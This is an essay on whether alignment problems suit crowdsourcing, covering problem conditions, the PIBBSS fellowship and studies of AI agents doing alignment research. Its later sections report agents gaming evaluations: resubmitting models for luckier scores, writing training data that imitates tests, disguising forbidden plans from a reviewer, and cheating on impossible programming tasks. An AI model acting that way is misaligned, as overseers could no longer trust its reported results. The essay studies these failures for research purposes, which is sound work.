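It may take years to learn whether methods for random networks carry over to trained ones. Meanwhile, anyone with an alignment problem has to decide whether to offer it to outsiders. Companies face the same decision about their own research, and in 2012 the management researchers Allan Afuah and Christopher Tucci proposed a way to make it in *Crowdsourcing As A Solution To Distant Search*. According to EPFL's *AMR Practice Award at the 2019 Academy of Management for Prof. Tucci*, a university notice about the article, they argue that posting a problem can turn a distant search into a local one, because an answer far from anything the firm knows may be close to what somebody in the crowd knows. Whether posting makes sense depends on the problem, the knowledge needed to solve it, the crowd, and the solutions the firm would have to evaluate.

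### Six conditions

Schenk, Guittard and Pénin (2019), in *Open or proprietary?*, combine Afuah and Tucci's conditions with those of later researchers. Three of the conditions carry over directly to alignment:

- The seeker can specify the problem easily and explain it to strangers.
- The problem is simple or splits into simple parts, so that people can work on it alone. This condition comes from other researchers, not from Afuah and Tucci.
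- The seeker can evaluate a solution cheaply.

Tacit knowledge, which people have but can't easily put into words, can be a reason for or against posting a problem. If a solution requires tacit knowledge that the seeker lacks and would find slow and costly to acquire, that is a reason to post it. But if solvers need the seeker's own tacit knowledge to understand the problem, a written statement will not give it to them. Help with the statement may matter a good deal. Schenk and colleagues report that by 2016 solvers had answered between 30% and 85% of the problems on InnoCentive, depending on the type of problem and how much the company's staff had assisted.

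Alignment needs three more conditions, because a solution can be correct and still be useless or harmful.

A problem for outside solvers should not require access to a closed model, meaning one that its developer doesn't release. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to find training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in small models that anyone can download. They published their code, so an outsider could continue this work. They also had an agent train an early version of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8, but nobody could repeat that part without Anthropic's permission.

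A solution should also be useful even if other parts of the plan fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes ten papers that each give evidence that a new system isn't secretly pursuing a goal of its own. If all ten rely on the same theory of how AI systems behave, they may all be wrong together. Suppose each paper has a 30% chance of missing a dangerous system. If the misses were independent, all ten would miss it about six times in a million. But if there is a 5% chance that the shared theory is false, and all ten miss the system whenever it is, the chance is at least 5%. Similarly, if a seeker draws every problem from one plan, a single flaw in that plan could waste all the outsiders' work.

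The last condition is that a solution should do little to help anyone make AI systems more powerful. Christiano asked applicants for "differential progress", meaning work that advances alignment more than it advances AI in general. A way to train models on far less data, for example, might make them easier to align, but it would also make capable models cheaper to build.

### Eight problems compared

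These conditions give quite different results for different parts of alignment:

| Problem | Reasons to post it | Reasons for caution | Fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Estimating how often a rare output occurs | A computer can score estimates on networks that anyone can generate | Good scores on artificial networks may not carry over, and the estimate is only as good as the detector of bad outputs | Good |
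| Proving theorems about oversight | Other theorists can check a proof, and nobody needs a model | The value depends on whether real judges resemble the ones in the theorem | Good |
| Reducing a known fault, such as agreeing with users' mistakes | Public tests and small open models exist | The tests may miss the worst cases, and a more pleasant product may reach the market sooner | Good, but AI systems can do it too |
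| Designing preferences that make an agent accept shutdown | Solvers can work from written conditions, and shutdown is useful even if the agent's other goals are wrong | Training a capable model to have the preferences is a separate problem | Good for the theory, mixed for the training |
| Interpreting trained networks | Open models are available, and many sciences study complicated systems | Researchers have no agreed test of an explanation, and some findings may help to build stronger systems | Mixed |
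| Detecting deception | Testers can create lies whose answers they know | Natural deception may look different, and the best deceivers may be closed models | Mixed |
| Saying what human values are | Philosophers, economists and psychologists know a great deal about the subject | Nobody agrees on what a correct answer would look like | Poor |
| Judging whether a whole safety argument suffices | Other industries have experience with safety arguments | The judge needs to understand every part, and a wrong verdict may not show until it is too late | Poor |

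A contest will fail if nobody can tell a good answer from a bad one, even if the problem meets every other condition. The need for a closed model is often easier to get around, because outsiders can develop a method on an open model and let a company's staff try it on its closed one.

Shallow Review, an online survey of AI safety research, describes each theoretical area in a sentence or two, and some of these descriptions are already close to problem statements. A theorist can tell from the one on asymptotic guarantees what there is to prove. Work on agent foundations aims for "philosophical clarity" about ideas such as agency, which gives a newcomer much less to start from. The survey lists four papers on asymptotic guarantees and ten on agent foundations, so researchers do not seem to have crowded into the better-posed area, though these numbers are small.

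### Splitting the middle cases

Problems with a mixed rating often contain a part that outsiders could take on. For example, sparse autoencoders, a tool for interpreting neural networks, break a network's internal activity into many features, each ideally corresponding to one concept. In 2024, Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied how often these features are active at the same time. He found that they don't occur independently and that the pattern has a heavy tail, with extreme cases more common than usual. PIBBSS, the organisation that hosted him, says this challenges a basic assumption about how sparse autoencoders behave.

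A statistician could have answered that question using a published model, without knowing anything about alignment. Explaining how a network works is different, because two explanations can predict the network's behaviour equally well on every test and still make different predictions about what it would do elsewhere. A contest might therefore suit questions about the tools better than questions about what a network has learned.

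It might also help to let solvers talk to each other. MIT Sloan Management Review's *Make Your Crowd Smart* distinguishes "search crowds" from other types. Search crowds suit well-defined problems of fairly small scope, and work best when the solution already exists somewhere and the seeker only has to find it. For complex problems that draw on several fields, people need to share what they learn and build on each other's work. Interpreting a neural network looks more like one of these complex problems, and a contest in which solvers hide good methods until the deadline would hinder that collaboration.

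In the study by Chen and colleagues, deception means that a model under pressure states something it knows to be false. A tester could ask a question neutrally, ask it again with an incentive to lie, and count how often the answer changes. The agents in the study found a training method that reduced deception in a small model, in a model 4.5 times larger, and in multi-turn conversations with an automated auditor.

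This kind of test would miss a model that gave the same false answer both times. To catch that, the tester has to know what the model believes, and it isn't obvious how to measure this. Another fellow at PIBBSS, Baram Sosis, spent the summer of 2024 comparing several methods of measuring a language model's beliefs while it reasons. So an outsider could work on lies under pressure today, but someone still has to find a test for lies that a model tells consistently.

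The shutdown problem divides into theory and training. A decision theorist can do the theory with only pen and paper, but training a capable model to have the right preferences requires the model, money, and some way to tell whether the training worked. The two jobs need different people, so the theorist's result could be correct and still never be used. A seeker should probably post the theory problem only if someone is ready to try the training.

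### Problems that still need a test

Human values are difficult to infer even with complete data. Christiano's list includes the question of whether researchers with unlimited time and complete knowledge of how people behave could work out even approximately what a person wants. For example, if a man buys cigarettes every day and says that he wishes he didn't, an economist who infers preferences from choices might conclude that he wants to smoke, while a doctor might conclude that he wants to stop and keeps failing. Even a complete record of his behavior wouldn't settle their disagreement.

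Another question on the list is closer to a problem statement. Researchers could create artificial agents whose values they know, and ask solvers to infer those values from the agents' behaviour. The antibody organisers made their test data this way, and a computer could score the results. But Christiano also requires that real people resemble some of the agents. The agents would therefore have to make mistakes as people do, and whoever built them would need to know which human actions are mistakes.

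Judging a safety argument is hard for a related reason. Bowkis and colleagues at UK AISI call the final judgement an overall safety assessment, which is an estimate of how likely it is that a new AI system is not pursuing a hidden objective. Researchers can't release the system to see whether it causes a catastrophe, so they have to rely on indirect evidence, such as tests of honesty or experiments on weaker models, and decide how far it applies to the new system. They then have to combine many pieces of evidence whose errors may be correlated.

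In other sciences, later experiments have corrected bad judgement of this kind. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travels through a substance called the aether, and they gave up the idea only after an experiment in 1887 and Einstein's theory in 1905. There might not be time to correct an error about a dangerous AI system.

Outsiders can still help with parts of the judgement. Engineers who write safety cases have proposed tracking related evidence with Bayesian belief networks, diagrams that show how the probability of each claim depends on others. Forecasters also have to combine judgements that may share the same error. Bowkis and colleagues suggest testing AI agents on sets of related events, and a seeker could give people the same task. Solvers would estimate the probability that several events all happen, and the seeker would score the estimates once the outcomes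 were known.

Outside experts can also judge other people's work. Bowkis and colleagues want to test oversight methods on tasks that are easy for a specialist to judge but hard for everyone else, using the specialist's verdict as the correct answer. A chemist could help in an afternoon by deciding which of ten arguments about a reaction are sound, without having to solve an alignment problem.

### Bringing outsiders into the field

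Researchers have to learn the field of alignment to judge a whole safety argument or find a test where none exists. The best-known programme that teaches it to people from other subjects is PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behavior in Biological and Social Systems). The organisation is now called Principles of Intelligence, but its fellowship has kept the old name.

The PIBBSS fellowship pairs researchers from fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, economics and political theory with AI safety mentors for three months. Most fellows have a doctorate or are working on one. The 2026 summer programme in London offered $4,000 a month and help with housing. PIBBSS has announced its first winter fellowship, in Cape Town from November 2026 to February 2027.

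Applicants don't need to have a project already. The staff match them with mentors and develop a project during the interviews, so someone who knows alignment and someone who knows the other field formulate the problem together. If the first version is badly posed, they can change it the next day, which is hard to do in a contest once hundreds of people have started work.

Under this arrangement, researchers have worked on questions that nobody had posted. PIBBSS lists a study that applied computational mechanics, a theory from physics, to the internal workings of language models. It also lists a proposal to use civil liability law to reduce catastrophic risks from AI. PIBBSS chose these examples for a funding application, so they are presumably among its best.

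PIBBSS has helped to organise workshops on particular topics in AI safety, and Principles of Intelligence offers two-year research posts in mathematics jointly with the Fields Institute in Toronto. A recruitment notice from Principles of Intelligence describes two more programmes in London. The Iliad Intensive is a broad introduction to technical alignment, and the Iliad Fellowship provides three months of mentored research.

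The published results of the main fellowship are encouraging but limited. In 2024 it had 12 fellows. Six of the eight mentors who rated their fellow's results gave them at least 7 out of 10, and most mentors thought this work was more useful than what they usually did. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory and planned to continue with alignment researchers afterwards. PIBBSS thinks this might not have happened without the fellowship.

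Training researchers costs more than running a contest. Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)* records grants of $1,686,290 for the fellowship, about six times what ARC paid out in its 2022 contest.

The effect of such programmes is not yet known, because nobody has published a comparison of participants with similar people who didn't take part. Thomas-Walters (2026), in *Do AI safety talent programmes work?*, examined 17 programmes, including PIBBSS, and found that none had a comparison group. Only two reported the response rate for the survey behind their claims. At MATS, a large research mentoring programme that was one of the more open about its data, 30% of former participants said they would have come without a stipend. People that motivated might well have started working on alignment without the programme.

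Thomas-Walters suggests comparing applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed. Programmes score their applicants, and a difference of a point or two near the cut-off is weak evidence of a difference in ability. If 60% of those just above the cut-off were working on AI safety 18 months later, against 45% of those just below, the programme would have raised the share by about 15 percentage points. A cohort of 12 is far too small for this comparison, so several programmes would have to pool their data. *Where do AI safety fellows go?*, which analyses a dataset of more than 600 former fellows from nine programmes, could help with the career records, but it lists how many of them stay in the field as an open question.

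The comparison also wouldn't show whether somebody equally good would have taken the job anyway. Outsiders might do well on this measure, since a field can replace a keen graduate more easily than its only specialist in some branch of geometry. Commenters on the audit disagreed about how much all this matters. One from MATS said that a major funder had examined the programme's impact in detail without publishing the results, and that the most important benefit, a lower risk of catastrophe, can't be observed in the near term.

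### AI systems as outside solvers

A problem that strangers can understand and a computer can score also suits an AI system. In *Reflections on the 2022 AMR Decade Award*, Afuah and Tucci (2023) add artificial intelligence, among other elements, to their framework for how crowdsourcing affects the profits of the organization seeking a solution. AI may change crowdsourcing more in alignment, because AI systems can take the place of the crowd.

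In research mathematics, for example, a project that used an internal OpenAI model produced a counterexample to ARC's conjecture about mechanistic estimates. Checking it by computer was important because, as Bowkis and colleagues point out, AI systems can produce convincing proofs that are wrong. They add that such behaviour seems to get worse on harder tasks. Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on programming tasks that nobody could complete honestly.

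Chen and colleagues gave AI systems an experimental problem. For each kind of bad behaviour, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 read a survey of earlier research and proposed training methods. Each agent described its method in a short paper before seeing any result, trained a small model for about 30 minutes, and sent the model to a separate program for scoring. The agents could see each other's results and try again for up to 48 hours.

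The score shows how much of the gap between the original model and perfect behaviour the training closed. If a model gave acceptable answers 40% of the time before training and 70% afterwards, it closed half of the gap. The researchers used three to five tests for each behaviour and combined the results with a geometric mean, which lowers the score when progress is uneven. A method that closed 0.8 of the gap on two tests and 0.1 on a third would score 0.4, compared with an ordinary average of 0.57. If any test showed no improvement, the score was zero. The researchers also rejected methods that made the model significantly worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

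For comparison, 28 people with an average of 2.5 years in AI safety each spent up to eight hours on ideas for the same tests. They covered seven of the ten behaviours. On all seven, the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to find a method that beat the best human idea. An agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

The comparison was uneven in the agents' favour. They could learn from failed attempts, while the human researchers submitted an idea once and never saw how it did. The agents' result was also the best of about 150 scored attempts, so luck raised it. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea both improved every test and left the model's other abilities intact, so the agents had a low standard to beat. Two of the three authors list an affiliation with Anthropic, which makes the model the agents used. Chen and colleagues don't treat the result as a direct contest between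 people and machines.

The researchers started 30 runs from a human idea and let the agents choose their own direction in another 30. Surprisingly, the two groups did about equally well, which suggests that on problems with good tests, an experienced alignment researcher's advice about where to begin may add little.

The study didn't test advice from other fields, because all 28 people already worked on AI safety. A language model rated their ideas slightly less novel than the agents' winning methods, at 36 against 39 for one behaviour and 41 against 42 for another. The agents tended to propose similar methods, and 98% of their methods for stopping a model from giving in to users' mistaken beliefs used the same basic technique. When the researchers accepted only novel methods, the winner did much better under the automated auditor for one behaviour and worse for the other. An expert from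 a distant field might suggest approaches that neither group thought of, but nobody has tried this.

### Who decides what to ask

The agents needed someone to choose the tests. When they worked with only one test, they found methods that didn't carry over to others. Methods that improved results on several tests usually did carry over, but people had selected and checked those tests beforehand. Chen and colleagues propose that people choose or build the tests, agents search for methods, and people refine what the agents find.

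People also had to anticipate cheating, which the researchers found in 39 of 1,601 attempts. Most of these agents had resubmitted an unchanged model hoping for a luckier score, but ten had made training data that imitated the tests, and eight had tried to disguise a forbidden plan from the reviewer. Some did more than one. The researchers warn that their agents weren't trying very hard to avoid detection, and that a more determined one might tamper with the scoring.

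This suggests that few people can state a good problem, which is probably true at the moment, but AI systems may learn to do part of it. Chen and colleagues suggest building a tool that takes a few examples of a newly discovered fault and writes a realistic test for it. Bowkis and colleagues expect that AI agents will eventually propose their own measures of alignment, and they worry that a subtle flaw in a measure would spread to all the work that relies on it.

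Judging whether a result matters seems harder to hand over. Systems trained on people's ratings tend to make the mistakes that reviewers don't notice, and they produce more work than anyone can read carefully. Organisations had trouble judging large numbers of ideas before AI agents existed. *Distant search, narrow attention* follows 922 organisations that received 105,127 suggestions from outside, and finds that they paid less attention to suggestions far from what they already knew, especially when they had more suggestions to deal with. A seeker with thousands of machine-written results might therefore overlook the unfamiliar ones that it posted the problem to find.

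Thomas-Walters cites a review by Weronika Żurek, who estimates that between 2,000 and 2,500 fellows will finish AI safety research programmes in 2026, while the field remains short of the senior mentors and grantmakers who decide which questions to ask and which answers to believe.

The most useful outsiders may be people with long practice in weighing evidence, such as safety engineers, auditors or epidemiologists. It is not known whether their judgement transfers to alignment, but an experiment could find out. Bowkis and colleagues propose that one team use an AI agent to hide errors in a collection of research papers while another team tries to catch them with AI help. The second team could include both alignment researchers and experienced reviewers from other fields. The organisers would know where the errors were, so they could count how many each group found.
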